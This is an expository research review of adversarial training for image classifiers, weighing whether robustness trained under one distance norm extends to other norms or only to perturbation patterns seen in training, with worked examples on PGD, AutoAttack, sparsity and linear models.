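# Does adversarial training on one distance metric give general robustness, or only robustness to the perturbation patterns seen in training?

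## Adversarial training and the question about it

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to give the right answer even when someone has altered the input to cause a mistake. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". In ordinary training, it learns from unaltered labelled pictures. In adversarial training, an algorithm first alters each picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered version. The trainer must define "slightly" beforehand, usually with a single mathematical measure of distance. Researchers disagree about how far the resulting robustness extends beyond that measure.

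Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

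Their explanation needs only a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights have average magnitude m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and a picture has thousands of them, so the total can change a lot even though no input moves by more than ε. Later classifiers are still vulnerable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested a wide range of them against a standard set of attacks, and nearly all those without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy.

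### Measuring a perturbation

The perturbation δ is the altered input minus the original. Its size depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ0 norm (not strictly a norm) counts the changed values, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value. The norm and a budget ε, the largest size allowed, define the threat model, which is the set of perturbations that a defence should withstand.

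Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, giving 3,072 values scaled between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the customary budgets as 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ budget allows every value to change, but by at most eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ1 budget is enough to change twelve values from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 budget is enough to change one value by 0.5, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each.

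These figures are conventions. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) found no rigorous argument for the usual ℓ∞ budget. They suspect that the choice is purely empirical.

### How the training works

Goodfellow and his co-authors trained on a mixture of clean images and images altered by one step of the kind that turned the panda into a gibbon. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this cut a network's error rate on such altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The formulation in use today comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

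min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), S the threat model, and E the average over images. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation in S that raises the current model's loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Old perturbations become less effective as the weights change, so the algorithm computes new ones at every training step.

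The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network of realistic size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which (despite its name) climbs the loss. Under ℓ∞ one update reads

x_new = P( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The update moves each value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the threat model, the projection P moves it to the nearest point inside. For ℓ∞, this just means clipping each value to within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.

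The sign function is specific to the ℓ∞ norm, and other norms need different steps. Croce and Hein derive each step by finding the δ of size at most ε that most increases a linear approximation of the loss with gradient w. The last column of the table shows the solution for an input of three values with gradient (2, −3, 6) and ε = 1.

| Norm | Usual CIFAR-10 budget | Steepest step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
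| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | ε · sign(w) | (1, −1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | ε · w / ‖w‖₂ | (0.29, −0.43, 0.86) |
| ℓ1 | 12 | ε on the value with the largest gradient, 0 elsewhere | (0, 0, 1) |

An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so an attack can change every value by the full amount, whether its gradient is small or large. Under ℓ1 the limit applies to the total change, which has the most effect when concentrated on the single most sensitive value. For the same model and image, the ℓ∞ attack therefore makes a faint change everywhere, while the ℓ1 attack makes a strong change in a few places. Adversarial training exposes the model only to the kind of change produced by the norm used in training.

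For real images, the ℓ1 step is less extreme than the table suggests. A value at 0.7 can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so a budget of 12 must be spread over more values. Croce and Hein calculated that, for a random image, the steepest step changes on average more than twice as many values as the budget, which here means more than 24 of the 3,072. Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD ignored this limit on each value when choosing the direction of a step. They enforced it afterwards by projecting onto the ℓ1 budget and then clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein showed that this only approximates the correct projection and leaves the attack unable to reach some perturbations the threat model allows, so these weaker attacks made models look more robust than they were.

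Training also depends on how well the inner search finds damaging perturbations. In practice people stop the search after a few steps, well short of the most damaging perturbation. Liang and colleagues warn that a poor solution can send the outer minimisation in a useless direction. In their one-weight example, the inner search can stop at a point where the gradient is zero, even though a much more damaging point exists, and training then makes no progress.

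### Measuring robustness

Two optimisation problems underlie nearly every measurement of robustness. One fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε

An evaluator runs this search on every test image and reports the robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. The other problem fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest distance to an error:

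minimise the size of δ, such that the model misclassifies x + δ

An image's robustness radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. If the search for this smallest perturbation and the search for any successful perturbation within a budget ε were both perfect, robust accuracy at ε would be the share of images whose radius exceeds ε. The radius is more informative because it gives a separate value for each image, while robust accuracy only records whether each image withstands perturbations up to ε.

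Neither search is perfect, and the errors all make the model look more robust than it is. A failed attack may have missed a perturbation that exists, and the size of the smallest perturbation a search finds is only an upper limit on the true radius. On the same 88 CIFAR-10 images and the same adversarially trained model, a widely used algorithm found a mean ℓ1 radius of 13.92, while the solver that Liang and colleagues built found 12.02.

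AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), is the usual remedy. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, which removes the need to tune them for each new defence and the risk of tuning them badly. Two are versions of PGD that reduce the step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss function. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

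One defence shows why the ensemble needs varied attacks. It classified 93.52% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and an exceptionally high 89.48% under PGD with the standard cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% under the full ensemble. Gradient masking causes such failures by making the gradients uninformative even though damaging perturbations exist. For example, multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the model's confidence so close to 100% that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. The second PGD version uses a loss that such rescaling leaves unchanged. The ensemble found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

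Differences of this size still appear in recent work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 training method whose models score 51.31% against 50-step PGD and 42.43% against AutoAttack, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein offered their AutoAttack ensemble as a minimal test, and newer work has built other ensembles, such as the one in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which uses attacks that seek the smallest perturbation.

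AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries for ℓ∞ at 8/255. The most robust entry reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. Each track of the leaderboard fixes one norm and one budget, and none of the four that Bunzel covers uses ℓ1. The 75.28% score therefore measures robustness to a strong attack within one threat model, but not how the same network would fare against perturbations outside it.

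### The pattern of a perturbation

To ask whether a model has merely learned to resist a certain kind of perturbation, one needs a way of telling the kinds apart that does not depend on their size. Liang and colleagues use the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm, the sparsity index:

sparsity index = ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₂

If a perturbation changes k values by the same amount c and leaves the rest alone, its ℓ1 norm is k·c and its ℓ2 norm is √k·c, so its index is √k for any c. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally gives the highest possible index, √3072, or about 55.4. Changing 12 values equally gives √12, or about 3.5, and changing a single value gives 1. Despite the name, a high index means the change is spread widely.

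When the changes are unequal, the index behaves like a soft count that gives little weight to tiny changes. For example, a perturbation that moves one value by 1 and 99 others by 0.01 has an ℓ0 norm of 100 but an index of 1.98, because the one large change accounts for nearly all of the perturbation's length. If all 100 changes were equal, the index would be 10.

The steepest ℓ∞ and ℓ1 steps in the table are at opposite ends of this scale. On a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ∞ step scores close to 55, and it falls short of the maximum only where a gradient is zero or a value has no room to move. An ℓ1 step that changes 24 values scores at most √24, about 4.9.

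The index does not measure which pixels change or whether the changes push the model towards an error. A control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how much the second omission can matter. They trained a network on digits with added random noise that moved every pixel up or down by ε. This noise is spread exactly as evenly as a gradient-sign perturbation, so it has the same index. The network still misclassified 86.2% of the gradient-sign examples, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. Training on perturbations with the same spread as the attack is therefore not enough to produce robustness, and any claim about learned patterns has to concern perturbations that an attack has aimed at the model.

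### The question

Does a classifier trained against perturbations under one norm become robust to small perturbations in general, or only to those spread over the image in much the same way as the ones used in training?

Liang and colleagues argued in 2023 that adversarial training may well give robustness only to the perturbation patterns seen in training, which this report calls pattern-specific robustness. A rival, geometric explanation is that the threat models defined by different norms overlap only partly, so a model can be robust throughout one and fail in another, whatever patterns it has learned. A third, more hopeful view is that adversarial training changes which image features the model relies on, and that some of the benefit carries over to perturbations not seen in training. Mądry and colleagues expressed an early hope of this sort when they conjectured that a network robust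 to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients. However, their conjecture concerned different attacks within one threat model and did not extend to robustness across norms.

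## The case for robustness only to trained patterns

Liang and colleagues first claimed in March 2023 that adversarially trained models "may only be robust to the patterns they have seen during training". The claim appears towards the end of a long paper that is mostly about a new attack algorithm. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, which Liang, Liang and colleagues presented at a workshop of the CVPR computer-vision conference later that year, is a condensed version that focuses on the claim and repeats it in the same words. Both papers use the sparsity index to measure these patterns.

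The wording around that statement is firmer in the workshop paper. The long paper says that PGD training on a single distance "may not be able to achieve" robustness that generalises, and the workshop paper adds "at all". The long paper concludes that such robustness "may be intrinsically difficult" to reach by adversarial training, while the workshop paper says it "is". The workshop paper contains no additional experiments, so its firmer wording rests on the same evidence.

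### An attack that needs no projection

The argument begins with a comparison of attacks, for which the group wanted one that works differently from PGD. PGD's projection is fast to compute only when a formula gives the nearest permitted point. Simple formulas exist for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and under ℓ2 two simple projections in sequence produce a permitted point, though not necessarily the nearest one. Nobody has such a formula for most other distances, so PGD is limited to these three norms.

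To get past them, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) used PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained optimisation, in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022) released the solver as software for neural networks in *NCVX*. PyGRANSO treats the distance limit as one more function to evaluate. At each step it computes a direction that trades off increasing the loss against reducing the constraint violation, so the search can leave the threat model and return. The loss and the constraints need gradients only almost everywhere, a condition that nearly every distance in use meets.

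Applying this directly was slow. Every value in an image must stay between 0 and 1, which means 3,072 range constraints for a CIFAR-10 picture, and an ℓ∞ limit adds thousands more. The group therefore folded the constraints together. The algorithm lists how far the current candidate violates each constraint, with zero for a constraint that holds, and requires the Euclidean length of that list to be zero. A candidate that violates two constraints by 0.03 and 0.04 has a folded violation of 0.05. Since the length is zero only when every entry is zero, folding doesn't change which images are permitted. The group calls the resulting method PWCF, for PyGRANSO With Constraint-Folding.

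AutoAttack's gradient attacks run for a fixed number of iterations, and in many of the group's trials this ended the search before it had found its best perturbation. PWCF instead stops when it is close to a point where no small change improves the result and the constraints hold to within a tolerance. If it reaches its iteration limit first, it reports how far it was from meeting those conditions.

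To test PWCF on distances that no rival method handles, Liang and colleagues used it to estimate robustness radii for 60 CIFAR-10 images under ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, then attacked each image with budgets of 0.8 and 1.2 times its estimated radius. A perfect solver would leave 100% robust accuracy at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger. With PWCF, robust accuracy under ℓ1.5 was 98.33% at the smaller budget and 13% at the larger, and under ℓ8 it was 93.33% and 1%. A few of the estimated radii were therefore too large, and some attacks missed perturbations that existed, but the method works at distances PGD cannot handle.

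### What the attacks found

Using this extra solver, the group attacked 500 validation images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, and computed the sparsity index of every perturbation. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values at the usual size, so the index can range from 1 to nearly 390. For the fixed-budget problem, they combined three norms, two losses and two solvers (PWCF and APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack). For the smallest-perturbation problem, they compared PWCF with FAB under the same three norms.

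Changing the norm made the most visible difference. With solver and loss held fixed, the histograms of the index moved from sparse to dense as the norm changed from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞. This is expected from the steepest steps for each norm, and would hardly support a new view of adversarial training by itself.

The solver also affected the perturbations. Under the same norm and loss, PWCF's perturbations covered a wider range of the index than APGD's and varied more than FAB's. Changing the loss had a larger effect on PWCF than on APGD. Cross-entropy grows as the model's probability for the correct label falls. The margin loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so it turns positive when the model errs. Neither loss consistently gave sparser perturbations. On a photograph of a fish, PWCF's changes were more concentrated near zero with the margin loss under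 ℓ2, but with cross-entropy under ℓ1.

Liang and colleagues say they are the first to quantify the diversity of attacks using sparsity, though Croce and Hein had already proposed a hypothesis about sparsity in ℓ1 training.

Some of PWCF's variety may come from how the group set it up. With unbounded losses, PyGRANSO gave too little weight to the constraints, so they capped the margin loss at 0.01 and, for ImageNet-100, cross-entropy at about 4.6, the value it reaches when the correct label's probability drops to 1%. Once a perturbation reaches the cap, making it more damaging doesn't improve its PWCF score. APGD has no such cap and keeps increasing the loss, so the histograms compare two solvers that maximise slightly different quantities.

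### More than one worst perturbation

Liang and colleagues argue that two solvers looking for the worst perturbation can produce different patterns because there is often no single worst one. With the simplest loss, which is 1 if the model errs and 0 otherwise, any perturbation that carries the image across a decision boundary reaches the maximum. When the budget exceeds the image's robustness radius, the threat model includes perturbations past the boundary, and all of them have the same loss.

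They draw this for ℓ1 in two dimensions. The threat model is a diamond around the image. Decision boundaries cut off some of its corners and edges, and every point in a cut-off region is a maximiser. Perturbations near a corner are sparse, because nearly all the change is along one axis, while those along an edge are denser. A solver's starting point and the way it moves determine which kind it returns.

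A small calculation shows how wide the choice can be. Suppose a linear classifier has weight 1 on 12 of an image's 3,072 values and weight 0.7 on the other 3,060, and errs once its score has shifted by 7. Like the group's drawing, this example ignores the limits on pixel values. The successful attack with the smallest ℓ1 norm changes seven of the sensitive values by 1 each, giving a norm of 7 and a sparsity index of √7, about 2.6. With a budget of 12, an attacker can instead spread the change evenly over the 3,060 less sensitive values. This shifts the score by 8.4, which also causes an error, but the index is now √3060, about 55. With a budget of 9, the second attack would shift the score by only 6.3 and fail, so the dense pattern works only when the budget exceeds the radius by enough.

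The argument is weaker for cross-entropy, which adversarial training normally uses instead of the 0-or-1 loss. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the score shifts further, so in the same calculation it is highest when the attacker puts all 12 units on the classifier's sensitive values. Any split among those 12 values does equally well, so ties remain, but they cover indices from 1 to about 3.5 instead of almost the full scale. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that other losses may change the set of maximisers. They expect the patterns to be even more complicated in a neural network, whose decision boundaries are far from straight, but they do not measure how many near-ties remain.

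The customary ℓ1 budget of 12 exceeds the radius for more than half of the 88 CIFAR-10 images the group plotted. Their estimates for the other two norms look different. The table gives PWCF's figures for a CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained on a perceptual distance that compares images using a neural network's internal features.

| Norm | Usual budget | Median radius | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
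| ℓ1 | 12 | 7.29 | 12.02 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255, about 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.030 |

Under ℓ2 the median radius is well above the budget, so for most of these images the attack found no error within the threat model and there is no region of equally successful perturbations to choose from. The radii are upper limits, so a better search might change this for some images. The long paper says that the budget exceeds the radius "of many samples", but the workshop paper omits this qualification. Both papers illustrate the argument with the ℓ1 case, which suits it best.

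One point in its favour is that adversarial training starts from a non-robust model. An ordinary network misclassifies nearly every image when attacked at these budgets, so early in training there should be plenty of room for ties under any norm.

### From patterns to robustness

Adversarial training fits the model to the perturbations that the inner search finds. If the search keeps finding one kind, even when many others would work equally well, the training data contain little else. Liang and colleagues argue that such a model "just cannot perform well on an unseen distribution (patterns)", because machine learning models generally do badly on data unlike their training data.

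They call this "a plausible explanation" for failures that others had already reported. Models trained under ℓ∞ do not achieve good accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, and ℓ1 attacks seem to be strong against models trained under any of the norms, including ℓ1. They also cite an observation by Mądry and colleagues that the loss has many distinct local maxima scattered across the threat model, as one would expect if a search visits only some of them. For the same reasons, they doubt that training on a perceptual distance avoids the problem.

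The explanation is attractive because it covers both an ℓ∞ model that fails under ℓ1 attacks and an ℓ1 model that fails against an unfamiliar ℓ1 attack, without a separate account of each pair of norms.

However, the training objective provides a good reply to the pattern argument. Adversarial training aims to lower the *maximum* loss over the threat model. If it succeeded, every perturbation in the threat model would have a low loss, including those never used in training, and it would not matter which of several tied maximisers the search had returned. Inside the threat model, the pattern argument therefore depends on training falling short of its objective. The objective does not constrain the loss outside the threat model, so there the argument depends on how networks extrapolate.

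### When the inner search misleads training

The usual justification for updating the weights on one perturbation per image is Danskin's theorem, from 1967. If only one perturbation maximises the loss, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the gradient at that perturbation. From this, Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against the gradient at any perturbation that maximises the loss lowers the worst-case loss.

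When two perturbations tie for the highest loss, a training step against one of them may not reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, both currently 0, and two tied perturbations, a sparse one with loss 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and a dense one with loss 1 − θ₁ + θ₂. The search returns the sparse one, whose gradient is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 against that gradient moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). The sparse loss falls to 0.5, but the dense loss rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss has increased. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced both losses. If the search can find the dense perturbation, the next step will correct the error, because that perturbation now has the higher loss. If the search keeps returning the sparse one, training will keep improving the model against sparse perturbations while the dense loss rises.

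The general form of the theorem, which Liang and colleagues state in an appendix, explains this. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, each has its own gradient, and describing how the maximum changes requires all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes 2023 work on the practical consequence, which is that the best update depends on all the maximising perturbations, and following only one can raise the robust loss. The 2023 work proposes Danskin's Descent Direction, an algorithm that approximates the best update from a finite set of adversarial examples.

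The other trouble is a search that finds no maximiser at all, as in Liang and colleagues' one-weight example:

min over θ of [ max over −1 ≤ x′ ≤ 1 of max(θx′, 0)² ]

This is a network with one weight θ and one training point, with input 0 and correct output 0. The inner max(·, 0) is the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. A training step with learning rate 0.1 on that input would reduce θ to 0.8 and the worst-case loss to 0.64. But the loss is flat at x′ = 0, so a gradient search that starts at the unperturbed input stays there. The gradient with respect to θ is also 0 there, so training leaves θ unchanged and the model just as vulnerable. Random starts are a common precaution, but half of all uniformly random starts would still get stuck, because the loss is also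 flat at zero for every negative x′.

The example proves that a bad inner solution can stall training, but not that this happens in networks of realistic size. Liang and colleagues note contrary evidence from Mądry and colleagues, whose experiments suggest that gradient searches usually end at losses close to the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem inexactly, but reports that training works well in practice, "at least when evaluated" against the perturbations used in training.

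Mądry and colleagues also give a theoretical defence of inexact search. If PGD stops at a local maximum, that point is still the highest on some smaller set S′ within the threat model. The theorem applies to S′, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to S′. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it also fits rather well with the view that training gives robustness only to the patterns seen. If the search always ends at perturbations of one kind, the sets S′ may contain only perturbations close to those, and the guarantee would not cover the rest of the threat model.

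### The missing experiments

Neither of the 2023 papers trains a model to test the claim. The obvious experiment would keep the norm and the budget fixed, train one model on sparse perturbations and another on dense ones, and attack each model with both kinds. If the pattern view is right, each model should be more robust to the kind it was trained on. Speed was probably one obstacle, since PWCF can take about ten times as long as APGD on the fixed-budget problem. Liang and colleagues say it may be a poor choice for training pipelines and that they did not design it to improve adversarial training.

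The papers also don't relate an attack's sparsity index to robust accuracy. If unfamiliar patterns cause the failures, robust accuracy should drop further as the index moves away from the values seen in training. Liang and colleagues report both quantities but don't plot one against the other.

The histograms comparing losses and solvers also come from a network without adversarial training. The group chose it so that every attack would succeed and the solvers could be compared fairly. But such a network has very small robustness radii, which leaves the most room for different successful perturbations. Adversarially trained networks, whose robustness is in dispute, may allow much less variety. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PWCF and APGD reach nearly the same robust accuracy when both use the margin loss, so PWCF's wider range of patterns does not seem to give it much advantage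 there.

### Later work along these lines

The evaluation half of Liang and colleagues' argument has held up well. They wanted evaluators to combine many solvers and report radii instead of accuracy at one budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* does both, and finds that different attacks work best on different images. Rankings also depend heavily on the budget. When it moves away from RobustBench's ℓ2 setting, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shift by at least five places. However, these results don't measure how training on one pattern affects a model.

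*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) makes a claim very close to the pattern view, without citing the 2023 papers. Hagai and Weiss split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained networks under ℓ∞ at 8/255 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. With the best settings for each problem, the networks averaged 73.36% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ but 27.87% under ℓ2. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, scored 58.76% under ℓ∞ and 52.96% under ℓ2. It also beat almost all of 69 ℓ∞ models from RobustBench under the ℓ2 attack. Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training fails on perturbations "only slightly different" from those used in training.

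"Slightly" is debatable. Their ℓ2 budget is 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. This is about three and a half times the usual 0.5, and it lets an attacker change a single value from black to full brightness, some 32 times what the ℓ∞ limit permits. The networks may have failed because some of the changes were much larger, rather than because the pattern was unfamiliar. One of their own controls supports this explanation, since training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations raised ℓ2 accuracy only to 28.62%. If unfamiliarity had been the main problem, training on ℓ2 perturbations should have helped more.

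*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* comes nearest to training on a controlled pattern, though it has a different purpose. In catastrophic overfitting, a model suddenly becomes vulnerable during training to a stronger attack in the same threat model, while still resisting the attack it trains on. This mostly occurs in training with a single ℓ∞ step. The paper tracks it with the square of the sparsity index, applied to the loss gradient instead of the perturbation, and proposes that it begins when the gradient is concentrated on few values and the ℓ∞ limit is aggressive.

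The proposed fix is to vary the norm of the training step between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which also varies the perturbation pattern. For the gradient (2, −3, 6), the ℓ2 step has a sparsity index of 1.57, the ℓ4 step 1.71 and the ℓ∞ step 1.73, the highest possible for three values. On CIFAR-10, steps with p of 32 or more gave better ℓ∞ robustness at first but then led to catastrophic overfitting, while lower values of p avoided it but gave less ℓ∞ robustness. Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack hardly changed with p. This seems to count against the pattern view, under which the training pattern should affect ℓ2 accuracy too.

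But the experiment changed the size of the perturbations as well as their pattern. With ε fixed at 8/255, a training perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.03 under ℓ2 and up to 1.74 under ℓ∞. If the ℓ2 attack used the same ε, its budget was a sixteenth of the usual one, and it may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

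## The case from the geometry of the norms

Switching norms changes the size of the training perturbations as well as their pattern, and the change in size supports a rival, geometric explanation. On this view, a model trained under ℓ∞ fails against ℓ1 attacks because they use perturbations outside its threat model, where training does not constrain the loss. Training may even raise the loss there, because the weights that best resist one norm can resist another poorly. Neither effect depends on the model having learned a pattern, and both would remain even if training always found the worst perturbation its threat model allows.

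### How far the threat models overlap

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, none of the three threat models contains another. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, compared with a budget of 0.5, and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, which is eight times the ℓ1 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget and uses only a twenty-fourth of the ℓ1 budget, but it is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

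Robustness under one norm still guarantees a little robustness under the others, because each threat model contains a small ball (the set of all perturbations up to a given size) in every other norm. The table shows the largest ball that fits, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

| Perfect robustness to | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 up to 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
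| ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Perfect ℓ∞ robustness therefore guarantees robustness within only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget and less than 1/380 of the usual ℓ1 budget. Any further robustness depends on how the network behaves outside the ℓ∞ threat model.

Adversarial perturbations found under one norm often fall outside the budget for another, even when the two balls overlap heavily by volume. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) used smaller CIFAR-10 budgets, 2 for ℓ1 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, and noted that most of the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. A typical point in that ℓ1 ball spreads its budget over all 3,072 values, so each changes by less than 0.001 on average. Attacks, however, end at atypical points. On ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10 and three other image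 datasets, none of the adversarial perturbations from an ℓ1 attack fitted the ℓ∞ budget, and none from an ℓ∞ attack fitted the ℓ1 budget. Of the ℓ2 perturbations, 16% fitted the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 and all did on MNIST. A defence could therefore remove every error inside the ℓ∞ ball without affecting any of the errors that an ℓ1 attack finds.

### The linear case

A linear classifier shows how the choice of norm affects training, because its worst-case perturbation has an exact formula. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where x is the input and w is the weight vector. The correct label y is +1 or −1, so the margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and the attacker tries to make this term as negative as possible.

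The steepest step for each norm, taken against the margin, is now the worst perturbation. Under ℓ∞ it costs the classifier ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and under ℓ1 it costs ε times the largest absolute weight. Both are cases of one formula:

worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p is the exponent of the attack's norm and q is the dual exponent, which is 1 for an ℓ∞ attack, 2 for an ℓ2 attack and ∞ for an ℓ1 attack. By Hölder's inequality, w·δ is never larger than ‖w‖_q times ‖δ‖_p, so no attack can reduce the margin by more than its budget times ‖w‖_q. For weights (2, −3, 6) and a budget of 1, the largest reduction is 11 under ℓ∞, 7 under ℓ2 and 6 under ℓ1.

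The formula solves the inner maximisation exactly, without a search, so the errors and ties that the pattern argument relies on cannot affect the result. To see which classifier this training favours, suppose an input has 100 values and two classifiers have the same clean margin of 0.8. One has a weight of 0.1 on every value, and the other has a weight of 1 on a single value and 0 on the rest.

| Classifier | Clean margin | Margin under ℓ∞, budget 0.1 | Margin under ℓ1, budget 2 |
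|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weights of 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| One weight of 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 |

Exact ℓ∞ training favors the one-weight classifier, which fails against a change to a single input value, while exact ℓ1 training favors the evenly weighted one, which fails against a faint change to every value. Under ℓ2 the two do equally well because both weight vectors have Euclidean length 1. If networks behave similarly, sparse attacks should do the most damage to ℓ∞-trained models. Consistent with this, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ℓ1 attacks expose the weakest point of ℓ∞-trained models from RobustBench.

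A compromise is possible in this example if the classifier uses k equal weights of 1/√k, which keep the Euclidean length at 1. The ℓ∞ attack then reduces the margin by 0.1·√k, and the ℓ1 attack reduces it by 2/√k. The product of these reductions is 0.2 for every k, so lowering one raises the other. At k = 20 both are about 0.45, and the classifier keeps a margin of 0.35 under either attack. But ℓ∞ training would still move from 20 weights to one, because that doubles the ℓ∞ margin to 0.7. The one-weight classifier fails under the ℓ1 attack because the training objective omits that norm, even though a classifier that resists both attacks exists.

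This assumes that the clean margin stays at 0.8 however many weights the classifier uses. With real data, the margin depends on which inputs carry information about the label, and this can make a compromise easier or impossible.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent approaches a solution of this kind for logistic regression on linearly separable data. Under ℓ∞ training, the direction of the weights converges to a robust maximum-margin direction that depends on the perturbation budget and differs from the one ordinary training reaches. The result holds for any constant step size, whereas earlier work needed steps that shrank exponentially with the number of inputs. Convergence is very slow, with a proven error bound of order ln ln T / ln T after T steps.

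### Sparse weights and sparse attacks

The same trade-off appears in classifiers trained only on clean inputs. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied support vector machines, linear classifiers whose training penalises margins below 1. They start from a theorem by Xu and co-authors that training such a machine against worst-case perturbations is equivalent to training it on clean data with an added penalty on its weights. The theorem holds under mild conditions, including that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly.

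The penalty uses the dual norm. Training against ℓ1 perturbations penalises the largest absolute weight, which tends to make all the weights similar in magnitude. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero.

Demontis and colleagues tested this on spam and malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to change as few features as possible. The spam filter recorded whether each of 200 terms appeared in an email, and the attacker could add or remove terms. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add them, since removing one might break the file. Each training set had 500 examples. As the attacker changed more features, the machine with the penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly, as the theory predicts for a sparse attack.

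These classifiers differed only in the penalty and its tuning, so their different responses to sparse attacks cannot come from patterns seen in training. The tuning rewarded evenly distributed weights and zero weights as well as accuracy, so the comparison doesn't test the penalties alone.

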